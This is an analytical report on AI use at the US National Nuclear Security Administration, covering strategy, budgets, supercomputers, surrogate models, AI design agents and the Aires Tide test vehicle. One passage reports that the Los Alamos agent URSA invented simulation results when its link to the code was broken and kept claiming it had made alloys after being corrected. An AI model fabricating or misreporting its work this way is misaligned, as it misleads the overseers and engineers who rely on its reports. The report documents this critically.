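# Artificial intelligence at the US National Nuclear Security Administration

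## What the agency does and what its AI strategy says

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. Congress established it in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency with its own administrator and its own accounts in the federal budget. It also works to prevent nuclear proliferation and terrorism, responds to nuclear and radiological emergencies, and supplies the US Navy with reactors and fuel. NNSA requested $32.8 billion for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. Of this, $27.4 billion is for warheads and the sites that design and make them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Nonproliferation and naval reactors would get about $2.4 billion each.

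Contractors run the sites, and a federal staff of about 2,000 oversees them. Three of the sites are weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico does weapons research and makes plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California has the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that briefly recreates some of the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. Sandia National Laboratories works on non-nuclear parts, including power sources and radiation-hardened microchips. *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (Williams, 2026), which NNSA's administrator gave to a House subcommittee in April, describes the production plants. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes uranium and lithium, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina extracts tritium. The Kansas City National Security Campus makes non-nuclear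 components, and the Pantex Plant in Texas works with high explosives. The laboratories, plants and test sites together make up what NNSA calls the nuclear security enterprise.

The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992. Until then, designers who had doubts about a warhead could detonate one and measure the result. Warheads change over time as tritium decays and needs replenishing, plutonium ages, and new parts replace old ones. NNSA now keeps them safe and reliable through simulation, experiments and inspection, without nuclear explosive tests, an approach called stockpile stewardship. Experiments can reproduce only parts of the physics. In April 2025, for example, the National Ignition Facility produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a record for the facility but a tiny amount compared with a weapon. Only simulation can combine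 the parts into a whole explosion, so computer codes became central to stewardship. The Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) program supplies these codes, along with supercomputers such as El Capitan.

### The 2023 strategy

ASC produced NNSA's published AI strategy for warheads, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), which sets out how the program planned to use AI over the following decade. Staff at the three laboratories and NNSA headquarters wrote it, and members of JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, commented on the text. The strategy is for ASC only and does not set policy for the nonproliferation or naval reactor offices. In the foreword, Thuc Hoang, then ASC's director, writes more broadly that AI could apply to every aspect of the nuclear deterrent mission if NNSA pays to adapt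 it.

Ahrens and colleagues divide the life of a warhead into four stages. In discovery, machine learning would combine laboratory measurements with small-scale simulations to predict how a new material, such as a safer high explosive, behaves. In design, the main tool is the surrogate model, a machine-learning model trained on the results of a slow simulation to approximate it quickly. Surrogates have run up to a thousand times faster than the simulation, with a loss of accuracy that Ahrens and colleagues call limited. A designer could use them to explore options that once took too much computing time.

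Manufacturing and certification pose a different difficulty because the plants make small numbers of unusual parts, and the failure of any one can be catastrophic. The paper proposes using AI to screen parts for defects in real time, much as software helps doctors read medical scans, and to take over inspections that people now do by hand. In the last stage, maintenance and surveillance of warheads already in the stockpile, software would look for anomalies by comparing readings from a component with its digital twin, a computer model of that particular part. A large AI model with further training on classified weapons documents would help staff trace the root cause of a defect and write the report on it. Almost all of this was a hope in 2023. The thousandfold speed-up is the only quantified result, and the paper cites no study for it.

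They proposed to spend on four things:

- demonstrations with the people who design, make and analyze weapons
- research on machine-learning methods
- data storage and networks that connect the sites
- training and recruitment

NNSA has little data for training AI models. Commercial AI was developed using data from the internet, whereas NNSA has few full-scale experiments and a fixed record of underground tests. Yet a good model may need tens of thousands to millions of training examples. Ahrens and colleagues propose filling the gap with simulated data. They also propose building known physical laws into the models so that they can learn from less data, an approach called physics-informed machine learning. However, a model trained on simulated data also learns the simulation's errors.

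The existing data are scattered across the enterprise in many formats. The plan is to leave them at their home sites and have each owner publish an interface through which the others can read them. ASC would rely on industry, which spends far more than it does, for the AI itself, though secrecy makes it hard to rely entirely on open or commercial products. An early project, for fiscal 2024, was a knowledge assistant for weapons designers. It would use an existing model, tuned on classified data, to help new staff learn what their predecessors had done.

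NNSA already puts its simulation codes through verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. These check whether a code solves its equations correctly, whether it matches experiments, and how far off its answers may be. Machine learning had no settled equivalent in 2023. Under the strategy, until researchers solve the problems of trust, anyone using AI for high-consequence decisions must either limit it to validated solutions or keep a human in the loop.

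This would stop an unvalidated model's answer from going straight into a decision about a weapon. But the document does not define a high-consequence decision or name a test, date or official to determine when the problems count as solved. It also does not specify what the human must do. A reviewer adds little without an independent way to check the output, such as running the full simulation on a sample of cases.

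### The Genesis Mission and its challenges

By late 2025 the Department of Energy and the White House had taken the lead on AI. The department issued its own AI strategy in September 2025, and on November 24 President Trump signed the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission. This program links the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI for work on energy and basic science as well as weapons. The order directs the department to build a shared system called the American Science and Security Platform, according to the department's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

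A week later, NNSA (2025) issued a request for information, a formal call for ideas that comes before any contract. It sought AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks that could help it develop and run AI on classified systems, prepare training data and improve models, and it asked what form such partnerships should take. The agency listed faster nuclear weapons development and nonproliferation among its purposes, and mentioned "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". ASC had planned in 2023 to adapt outside technology for its own use, whereas NNSA was now inviting outside companies into long-term collaborations with the whole agency.

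The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, which came out in February 2026, has 26 entries, from fusion power to particle physics. Seven concern nuclear security, and an eighth deals with materials for strategic deterrence:

- **Threat assessment and response:** combine sensor readings, simulations and intelligence for emergency teams.
- **Historic nuclear data:** turn eight decades of paper reports, photographs and drawings into data that simulations can use.
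- **Experimental capacity:** plan and steer experiments at crowded facilities so that each one yields more.
- **Design and production:** join the laboratories' designs and the plants' processes in one digital twin of the enterprise.
- **Safeguarding nuclear materials:** search satellite images and other data for signs of proliferation.
- **Streamlining production:** draft safety analyses and work plans for hazardous facilities.
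- **Attribution:** speed up the forensic work that traces nuclear material to its origin.
- **Materials for deterrence:** connect simulation, robotic laboratories and qualification tests in a single workflow.

The department promises large gains from AI. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would invent and test methods of purifying plutonium in days instead of months. Planning and paperwork for hazardous facilities would take less than half as long as they do now. New weapons would reach the military "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost". The department gives no budget or deadline for these targets and no trial results to support them.

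The plans still include human oversight, but they now give AI more autonomy. In 2023, keeping a human in the loop was a restriction to compensate for models that nobody could yet fully validate. The 2026 entries describe AI steering experiments in real time and "autonomously configuring and running large simulation campaigns", with approval gates and audit logs. The department lists validated models that report their own uncertainty among the things its projects still have to build, so by its account the 2023 problem had not been solved.

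In one of the eight entries, the department writes that most of the safety rules at hazardous facilities were well meant but are "no longer compatible with the urgency of NNSA's modernization and production mission". It proposes using language models to process the rules and produce the required analyses, under expert oversight. A plausible but wrong answer would perhaps be easier to miss here than in the other entries, because the output is a document and a flawed one can look correct.

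### From stewardship to production

That talk of urgency comes from the top of the agency. Williams testified to Congress in April 2026 that NNSA "will no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on weapons production. He called restoring production capacity his highest priority and acknowledged that many large projects had suffered "embarrassing schedule delays and cost overruns". Los Alamos is to make at least 100 plutonium pits by the end of 2028 and later produce more than 60 a year. A new team is to demonstrate novel weapon systems within two years and have them ready for the military within two more years.

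NNSA's budget request also favors production. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency asked for 65 percent more for production modernization than Congress had provided in regular funding for 2026, and 38 percent more for weapons research and engineering. Stewardship science would therefore still grow, and Williams praised it as the modern foundation of the deterrent.

For AI, the change is less abrupt than it may seem. Ahrens and colleagues already wanted to design future warheads faster and make plants more efficient, and two of their four stages are design and manufacturing. But they presented AI as a support for the stewardship program and gave much of their attention to whether people could trust its results. Williams mentions AI mainly as a way to speed up the discovery, optimization and manufacture of "new materials and weapons designs", and his written statement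 doesn't discuss validating it. That omission may not mean much, since a budget statement is meant to win funding and the 2023 text was a research plan.

The two aims conflict over novel designs. Staff can check an AI model's answer about an existing warhead against years of inspections and well-tested simulations, but they have less of this evidence for a novel design. The 2023 rule therefore matters most for the projects Williams wants done fastest.

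### The AI budget

The Department of Energy adds up its AI spending in a "crosscut", a tally across many accounts that includes both research and the purchase of commercial AI tools. NNSA's part, in millions of dollars, is as follows:

| | Fiscal 2025 (enacted) | Fiscal 2026 (enacted) | Fiscal 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| Nonproliferation | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
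| Naval reactors | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| **Total** | **175.6** | **282.6** | **224.7** |

AI funding rose by 61 percent in 2026, and NNSA then requested a fifth less for 2027. Nearly all of the change is in weapons funding, and the department does not explain the drop. The 2027 weapons money would pay for hardware, the second year of a set of pilot projects called AI for Nuclear Security, and moving several of those projects into early production use. The nonproliferation money would fund the detection of foreign weapons programs and studies of how AI might help an adversary get a nuclear weapon.

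The AI request is about 0.7 percent of the agency's $32.8 billion total. The weapons part of it is less than a fifth of the $910 million that NNSA wants for ASC, so the AI tally evidently leaves out most of the cost of supercomputers and simulation codes. AI would make up 2.2 percent of the nonproliferation account, compared with 0.6 percent of the weapons account.

The administration's large proposed increase in AI funding is outside NNSA. It requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run the Genesis Mission and pay for several new AI supercomputers. That is more than five times NNSA's AI request. Without the new office, the Energy Department's AI request would be $769 million, down from $889 million in 2026. The office would also support supercomputers at the national laboratories, so some of its money could help weapons work without appearing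 in NNSA's figures.

Congress has so far been less supportive than the administration hoped. The House Appropriations Committee approved its energy and water bill by 34 votes to 25 on May 20, 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *House Appropriations passes energy and water bill* (2026). The bill would give NNSA $27.1 billion, 7 percent more than in 2026 but $5.7 billion less than it requested. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) explains that the administration had planned to fund the new AI office with unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law, but the committee left out that transfer. Picon's *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (2026) reports that the bill would still increase spending in support of AI.

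The two armed services committees backed more, with totals close to the request at $32.8 billion in the House and $32.3 billion in the Senate. Their bills only authorize spending, and an appropriations act has to provide the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own energy and water bill on November 12, six weeks into fiscal year 2027. Such delays are common, and President Trump signed the 2026 act on January 23, almost four months into that fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

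## Weapons simulation, machine learning and El Capitan

NNSA's fastest supercomputer for weapons simulations is El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL). It cost $600 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with more than 44,000 AMD chips, each combining a conventional processor and a graphics processor. Graphics processors do many calculations at once, which suits both physics codes and AI. The chips are spread across about 11,000 nodes, which are separate computers that work together on a problem.

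The laboratory unveiled El Capitan in November 2024, used it for unclassified research for a few months, and moved it to a classified network at the end of March 2025. In May, NNSA officials McConnell and Hoagland (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in their *Joint Testimony Statement* that it was already running "classified, full 3D nuclear weapon simulations". LLNL dates the official start of classified production to September 2025, so the first weapons runs took place while staff were still preparing the machine.

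All three weapons laboratories use El Capitan. According to Sandia Lab News, they began adapting their codes together in early 2020, before the machine existed, by testing them on early versions of the hardware. Before El Capitan moved to classified work, LLNL had to give the other two laboratories its plans for access and support.

LLNL's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) explains that Tuolumne, a smaller machine with the same chips, remains unclassified for open science. It has 1,152 nodes and about a tenth of El Capitan's peak speed. Researchers can publish the work they do on Tuolumne, so outsiders can see methods that the laboratories may also use on classified problems.

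### How fast it is and what it does

Official statements often confuse two figures for El Capitan's speed. The theoretical peak, 2.79 quintillion operations a second, assumes that every chip is busy all the time. The measured speed comes from Linpack, a test in which a machine solves a huge set of linear equations, and determines the machine's place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. McConnell and Hoagland gave senators the peak speed and the benchmark ranking in the same sentence, as if the ranking were based on the peak. *The Machine That Kept the Peace* (2026), an article on El Capitan's predecessor Sierra, gives the latest measured speed, 1.809 quintillion, and calls this 22 times Sierra's peak, but that ratio is correct only for El Capitan's theoretical peak.

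Two other benchmark results, from NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025), show how much the speed depends on the task:

| Measure | Quintillion operations a second | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak | 2.79 | None; every chip fully busy |
| Linpack | 1.742, later 1.809 | Dense linear equations |
| HPCG | 0.017 | Memory-heavy work, typical of science codes |
| HPL-MxP | 16.7 | Lower-precision arithmetic, as in AI |

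El Capitan reaches less than 1 percent of its peak performance on the memory-heavy test. It still came first in all three tests in June 2025, and Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026) called it the world's fastest a year later. A more practical measure for weapons work is the number of three-dimensional problems it can run in a day, which LLNL puts at 3,000 at standard resolution or 170 at high resolution.

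Livermore's designers used El Capitan in 2025 for the annual assessment of the stockpile. They ran sets of 3D simulations at medium resolution and several more at high resolution. A set of runs lets designers vary whatever they are unsure of, such as a material property or a manufacturing flaw, and see how much the result changes. Officials describe this work only in general terms and do not say which questions the designers studied, how well the simulations matched old tests, or how much of the computing time went to AI. That share may be small, since Livermore staff told Nextgov/FCW in June 2026 that they were still trying to figure out how to fit AI into their workloads.

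In a rare public example from a current warhead program, Sandia analysts cut the time to build and test a computer model of the W93, a planned submarine warhead, from six months to six weeks. NNSA credits AI tools and better numerical methods, and says the simulations ran 35 times faster on new graphics processors. It does not separate these effects, so AI's contribution is unknown.

### How a surrogate model works

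Even on El Capitan, a designer can't run the full code for every idea, which is why surrogate models were the main design tool in the 2023 strategy. Building and using one takes six steps:

1. Choose the inputs to vary, such as the thickness of a layer, and set a range for each.
2. Run the full simulation at points spread across those ranges.
3. Train a neural network to predict the simulation's outputs from its inputs.
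4. Test the network on runs held back from training.
5. Use it to search a large number of designs.
6. Run the full simulation on the best few to confirm them.

Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*, used a surrogate of this kind to model a copper plate striking a copper target with an uneven surface. They described the surface with four numbers and trained the surrogate on 1,024 full simulations. The surrogate produces a result in about 10 milliseconds, while the full code takes 30 minutes. Its average error on held-out designs was under 5 percent.

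The savings depend on how many designs someone wants to try. Suppose that a full simulation takes 10 node-hours (one node working for ten hours), that training needs 10,000 simulations, and that the surrogate is 1,000 times faster. The training runs cost 100,000 node-hours before the surrogate has evaluated anything. Each design after that costs 0.01 node-hours, so for N designs:

- full simulation: 10 × N node-hours
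- surrogate: 100,000 + 0.01 × N node-hours

For a million designs, the surrogate takes 110,000 node-hours and the full code takes 10 million. The surrogate therefore reduces computing time by a factor of about 91, rather than the 1,000 that its speed suggests. The two take the same computing time at about 10,000 designs, and the surrogate takes more below that number. A few confirmation runs at the end would add little computing time.

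The comparison also overstates the surrogate's advantage, because nobody would run a million full simulations. A good search method may need only a few dozen to find a strong design. Surrogates are most valuable for tasks that need a vast number of evaluations, such as estimating uncertainty, or when many people reuse the same surrogate.

### Where surrogates fail and what NNSA proposes

A surrogate is reliable only near its training data, but a search for the best design tends to move toward the edges of that range or to places where the surrogate overestimates performance. *Co4ICF* (2026), a paper on fusion design, warns that accuracy can fall sharply when a search leaves the training range. Held-out runs don't reveal this, since they come from the same range as the training runs. Checking the chosen design with the full code catches a false success, but it can't recover a good design that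 the surrogate wrongly ruled out.

Comparing a surrogate with the full code cannot reveal errors in the code itself, because the surrogate reproduces them. Only experiments can expose such errors, and there are few. Kelli Humbird, a Livermore physicist, told Gizmodo in *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* that the National Ignition Facility can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year.

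Physics-informed learning, one of NNSA's answers, builds known laws into the training. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its prediction error. The physics-informed version adds a penalty:

total error = prediction error + λ × violation of the physical law

The number λ sets how heavily the violation counts. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026), for example, tried a network with a penalty for breaking the conservation of energy, which steers the network away from impossible answers. This is a modest safeguard, because a wrong prediction can still conserve energy, and a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. It also can't correct a law that the simulation itself gets wrong. For that reason, Livermore's fusion team was already adding a second stage in 2018 that corrects the trained model with experimental data, as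 Spears described in *Deep learning for physics*.

Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, which NNSA already applies to its codes, address the errors more directly. Analysts run a code on problems with known solutions, compare it with experiments it was not tuned to match, and vary the uncertain inputs to see how much the results change. Sandia's software for this, Dakota, combines many fast, rough simulations with a few that take much more computing time, and NNSA reports speed-ups of up to a hundredfold. A surrogate adds its own error, which analysts can test by checking whether its uncertainty ranges contain the right answer as often as they should.

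These checks work well for uncertainties that someone has thought to include, but they reveal little about missing physics. Validation can only cover conditions that experiments reach.

The Genesis Mission's plan to digitize historic nuclear data would give analysts more data to validate against, including the only measurements of complete nuclear explosions. But the United States carried out only a little over 1,000 nuclear tests, on older designs, and digitizing the records can't add more tests. Old files also need careful interpretation. In fusion research, experimental records typically lack consistent labels and failed shots often go undocumented, according to Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*.

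In the mission's challenge on experimental capacity, AI would help plan and steer experiments. This goes further in one respect, because the experiments would produce new data. An experiment can also show that the model that selected it was wrong. The last step, from experimental results to a whole weapon, would still depend on simulation and judgment.

### The 2022 ignition forecast

The best evidence that such methods can predict a real event comes from the National Ignition Facility. A Livermore team used machine learning to forecast the odds of ignition there a few days before the facility first achieved it, on December 5, 2022. That experiment produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy.

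*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The team began with an August 2021 shot that came close to ignition, and with later attempts to repeat it, which gave varying results. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the fuel capsule with eight inputs, including uneven compression and unwanted mixing of materials, and trained a surrogate on the results. They then used the surrogate to work backward from each shot's measurements to the combinations of inputs that could have produced them. This takes about a million evaluations, far too many for the full code. From these combinations, the team built a statistical model of how much real shots vary.

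The December shot had a more energetic laser pulse and a thicker capsule, so the old surrogate no longer applied. With perhaps two weeks before a shot, the team could not run another 30,000 simulations. They ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and used them to adjust the existing surrogate, a technique called transfer learning. They then fed the variation from earlier shots into the adjusted surrogate to get a range of likely energies for the new design.

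According to LLNL, the team put the chance of ignition at 50.2 percent, while Kustowski and colleagues give the figure as 48 percent. A later paper, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), reports a probability above 70 percent. Humbird told Gizmodo that changes to the model's physics after the first forecast had raised the probability from about 50 percent to 70. The actual advance prediction was therefore about 50 percent.

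A forecast of even odds would have looked reasonable whether the shot worked or not. The comparison with the August 2021 design is more informative, because the model correctly gave the new design a much higher chance of ignition. The published figures for the older design differ, though, with LLNL giving it a 17.3 percent chance and Kustowski and colleagues 7 percent. After the first success, Humbird cautioned that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the new design also matched their predictions, which is better support for the model than the first success.

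People designed the shot using conventional simulations, and the machine-learning surrogate only estimated how well the design would withstand real-world flaws. A similar estimate could be useful for warheads. However, the fusion team could check its estimate within days and then fire more shots, which weapons designers cannot do with a complete warhead.

### AI agents that run the simulations

The laboratories have since begun to connect language models to their simulation codes. Livermore's Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) takes a goal in plain English and divides the work among AI agents. One proposes designs, another sends simulations to the supercomputer and monitors them, and others prepare the geometry or train surrogate models.

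In *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues (2025) used MADA to improve a fusion capsule. They trained a surrogate on about 3,000 simulations, and an agent used plots of the surrogate's predictions to decide what to try next. By the ninth round, all 20 of the agent's designs were above the ignition threshold, though only in simulation. The researchers list calibration against experiments, uncertainty quantification and validation among the steps still needed before the method could guide a real shot.

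Menon and colleagues tested MADA on three problems, using OpenAI models on Tuolumne. In the first, MADA ran 40 simulations in 40 minutes and improved the design score by 10 percent. They write that such a study typically takes an expert days, but they did not time one. In the second, MADA searched the copper-plate surrogate for the surface that produced the smallest jet of material. It found that surface in all five attempts, while many conventional searches got stuck. However, the surface was flat, which a model with some knowledge of physics could guess. When asked for the largest jet, MADA found a good design but not the best one.

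The third test was closer to production work, with 1,800 simulations and ten variables. After 200 initial runs, MADA proposed refining the two best designs and swapping some of their features. The swap led to the best result of the campaign in a study of 60 runs. Menon and colleagues argue that an ordinary search around the single best initial design would have missed it, but they did not run one for comparison. They also found that fully autonomous agents wasted computing time on badly planned runs, so they added points where a person had to approve the next study.

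Los Alamos has a similar system called URSA. *URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that fits a statistical model to past runs and uses it to choose the next. URSA found a near-optimal fusion target in fewer than 10 simulations, while Bayesian optimization took 47 in its best case from a small initial sample and 65 from a larger one. The comparison covered only a few trials with a simplified one-dimensional code, and URSA also had a paper on the design principles and instructions that included a target yield. The result shows that prior knowledge can save simulations, which matters when each one takes a lot of computing time, but it doesn't show that an agent would do as well on a new problem with no literature to read.

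URSA has also fabricated results. In one trial, the agent noted that its connection to the simulation code was broken, then invented results, drew a plausible curve and reported a successful optimization. In another, it claimed to have made and tested metal alloys, and it kept claiming this after researchers pointed out that it had no means of doing so. A reviewer who reads only the final report could easily miss the deception. Grosskopf and colleagues recommend keeping logs that the language model does not control.

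Radha and colleagues, at Los Alamos and NVIDIA, tested 22 language models on 250 expert-written questions about fusion, with three attempts at each question and no internet access. Three language models graded the anonymized answers. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, with 69.2 points out of 100. Calculations were the hardest, and the graders found critical errors in 58 to 71 percent of numerical answers, depending on the model. More capable models than those named in the study were available by the time it came out in October 2026, so these rates may overstate the current problem, but calculations still need to be checked.

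Radha and colleagues also tested whether specialized training helps, which is relevant to NNSA's plan to tune models on classified data. Training a mid-sized open model on 1.3 million scientific documents and about a million practice questions raised its score by 10.7 points, though it did worse on 53 of the 250 questions and remained far behind the best general models. Being able to look up papers raised a small model's score by about 14 points but made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's. The researchers advise laboratories to test existing models before paying for extensive training, but they expect that training to be more useful for proprietary subjects. Classified weapons work may be such a case, since little of it should be in a commercial model's training data.

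Insiders ran all these tests of agents and language models, and the published examples concern fusion, materials and fluid physics. They are good evidence for using AI to set up runs, search designs and estimate odds, with experts and full simulations checking the results, but they do not directly measure how accurate AI is on a warhead.

### Mission and Vision

Los Alamos announced in October 2025 that it plans to add two machines, Mission and Vision. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is to build both with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Mission is for NNSA's classified work and is planned to begin operating in late 2027. Vision, which follows an earlier machine called Venado, is for unclassified science and AI research. The pairing resembles El Capitan and Tuolumne, but the new chips are designed more for AI. Much AI work uses low-precision arithmetic, while weapons codes generally need high precision,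 so Mission's speed on AI tasks will be a poor guide to how much faster it can simulate a weapon.

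## Commercial AI models in weapons design and the dispute over them

NNSA's laboratories write their own simulation codes, but their most capable language models come from companies. The best known are OpenAI's reasoning models, which run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. These models are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the partnership in January 2025. That May, OpenAI staff arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The briefcases held the weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, for a model called o3. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it without contacting its developer, so the laboratory could move Venado to a classified network, separated from the public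 internet, and run o3 there. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in late August that this was under way.

Staff at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share Venado. They type questions from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not see the questions or the answers. Because Venado is isolated, someone has to bring in new weights whenever the laboratories want a newer model. Moving Venado cut off several unclassified research projects, which Vox gives as one reason for buying the Mission and Vision supercomputers. NNSA (2026) expects to fully deploy them in 2027 and 2028.

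### What staff use it for

The laboratory says Venado's uses include studying plutonium aging and protecting against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, said the agency was using its computers and AI to analyze diagnostic data, plan experiments and improve how facilities run. Mike Lang, director of Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI might help find a high explosive that doesn't go off when dropped, or parts that are cheaper and safer to make.

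These are mostly aims, and the laboratories have not published error rates for o3 on classified work or an example of a weapons problem it solved. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". His account is good evidence that staff find o3 useful, but they could also come to depend on a tool that is sometimes wrong.

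The language model is separate from the simulations that run on the same machine. Grider described taking a simulated weapon, giving it a defect and blowing it up "1000 different ways". Physics codes run those simulations, though a language model can help set them up or interpret the results. Vox describes the records of past nuclear tests as training data for AI. There is no public evidence that anyone has retrained o3 on them, and a model can use a document without retraining if a user includes it with the question.

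### Newer models and other suppliers

Public accounts of Venado still name only o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and has since replaced several times. The laboratories may have installed a newer model without announcing it. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published that December, mentions "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming them. The agreement it announces is a framework for later projects and does not supply a model.

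In January 2026, NNSA hired Amazon Web Services to connect its AI and cloud software to the laboratories' supercomputers, according to Williams's *Remarks at SW21* (2026), given at a symposium on strategic weapons. By June 30, the agency had authorized an Amazon cloud environment for secret and restricted data, its first for the whole enterprise, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026). Neither announcement lists the AI models that staff can use there.

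Williams told FedScoop's audience at an Amazon event that the government "can no longer set the pace" because industry spends so much more on AI. A cloud service makes it easier to keep up, but it also makes the agency more dependent on its suppliers, and politics can interrupt that supply. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that by early March 2026 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which had been working with NNSA on screening nuclear questions.

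The cost of all this is unclear. In his speech to the symposium, Williams said NNSA would spend $600 million on AI "this year alone", more than twice the $282.6 million in the Energy Department's tally for fiscal 2026. He did not explain the difference, but he may have counted supercomputers or other spending that the tally leaves out.

### How the laboratories made Aires Tide

Aires Tide is the most detailed public example of a commercial AI model being used to help design nuclear weapons hardware. It is a flight test vehicle, an 11-foot cone filled with instruments meant to measure the heat and vibration a weapon would experience on the way to its target. The three laboratories and the Kansas City plant developed it together. NNSA calls it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission, although work on it began in October 2025, a month before the executive order that launched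 the mission.

Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained the method in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. His team connected an AI model to its simulation tools. An engineer set a goal, such as a structure that holds the payload in place without overheating as the vehicle passes through the atmosphere. The AI then ran simulations, compared the results and offered several options. The simulations of heat flow and vibration ran on El Capitan. Engineers normally set up each case by hand, and Turner said the new method left them more time for other engineering work.

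The article calls the model "OpenAI Version 3", which is probably o3. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) describes it only as a leading commercial model, licensed to the laboratories with safeguards configured for national security work.

The team used the AI to help shape the inside of the vehicle and decide where to put sensors and power connections. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests, to debut*, the team made a carbon-fiber prototype in January 2026 and several smaller versions. They printed the final shell in Inconel, a heat-resistant alloy of nickel, chromium and iron. They nested its seven pieces inside one another so that the printer could make them all at once, in less than six days.

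In May the team dropped two smaller versions from a hydrogen balloon at about 32,000 feet over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. At least one was half the size of the final vehicle. Flight controls kept them stable while sensors recorded shock and vibration. The team recovered one of the two. The full-size vehicle went on display on the National Mall in Washington in June. No public account describes a flight of that version.

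Turner said one difficulty was getting all the sites to share design files. The Genesis Mission's challenge on design and production is aimed at this problem. Aires Tide suggests that the sites can share files for a single, fairly simple product. A warhead has many more parts, and more of them are secret or hazardous to make.

### "15 times cheaper and seven times faster"

NNSA (2026) announced that the laboratories had developed Aires Tide "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". It gave no costs and did not name the project or process it used for comparison.

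Sandia National Laboratories has published the only timings. The team designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026. The same process would normally take about two years, so the work was about five times faster. A sevenfold improvement would mean the usual process takes 35 months. The five months ended before the balloon drops. From October to the drop on May 19 is about seven months, which is three to four times faster than usual if the normal two years include a flight test.

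The sevenfold figure may refer only to making the vehicle. That would fit NNSA's mention of "traditional manufacturing" and a statement by Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, that the team was producing vehicles in weeks at one-fifteenth of the usual cost. If so, it is misleading to say that the laboratories *developed* the vehicle seven times faster. It is also unclear whether the cost figure includes design work, staff at four sites or time on two of the government's largest supercomputers.

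Even if both figures are right, they don't show how much AI contributed. Printing seven pieces at once saved time and money however the team designed them. Separating the effects would require comparing the project with a similar vehicle designed without AI and printed the same way. Turner told SIGNAL Media that Sandia has data for comparing costs and times with earlier projects, so the agency could probably settle some of these questions by publishing the data.

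### What a balloon drop can show

The drops tested whether a printed vehicle could hold together, fly stably and send back data. They also produced measurements that engineers can compare with the simulations, though the laboratories have not published a comparison. Flight tests are an important source of evidence about the stockpile. If test vehicles become much cheaper, the laboratories can fly more of them and accept that some will fail.

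But the drops were far gentler than the flight of a missile warhead. Without air resistance, an object falling 32,000 feet (about 9,750 meters) would reach:

speed = √(2 × 9.8 × 9,750) ≈ 437 meters per second

Air resistance makes the real speed lower. A warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000 meters per second, 16 times as fast. Energy rises with the square of speed, so each kilogram of the warhead has about 250 times as much energy to lose, much of it as heat. The drops therefore could not test how well the AI's design withstands the heat of re-entry. Their conditions were closer to those of a gravity bomb, which falls from an aircraft.

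Engineers also can't apply measurements from a half-size copy directly to the full-size structure, because a copy made of the same material vibrates at about twice the frequency. Sandia's wind tunnel tests may fill some of the gaps, but the lab has not published the results.

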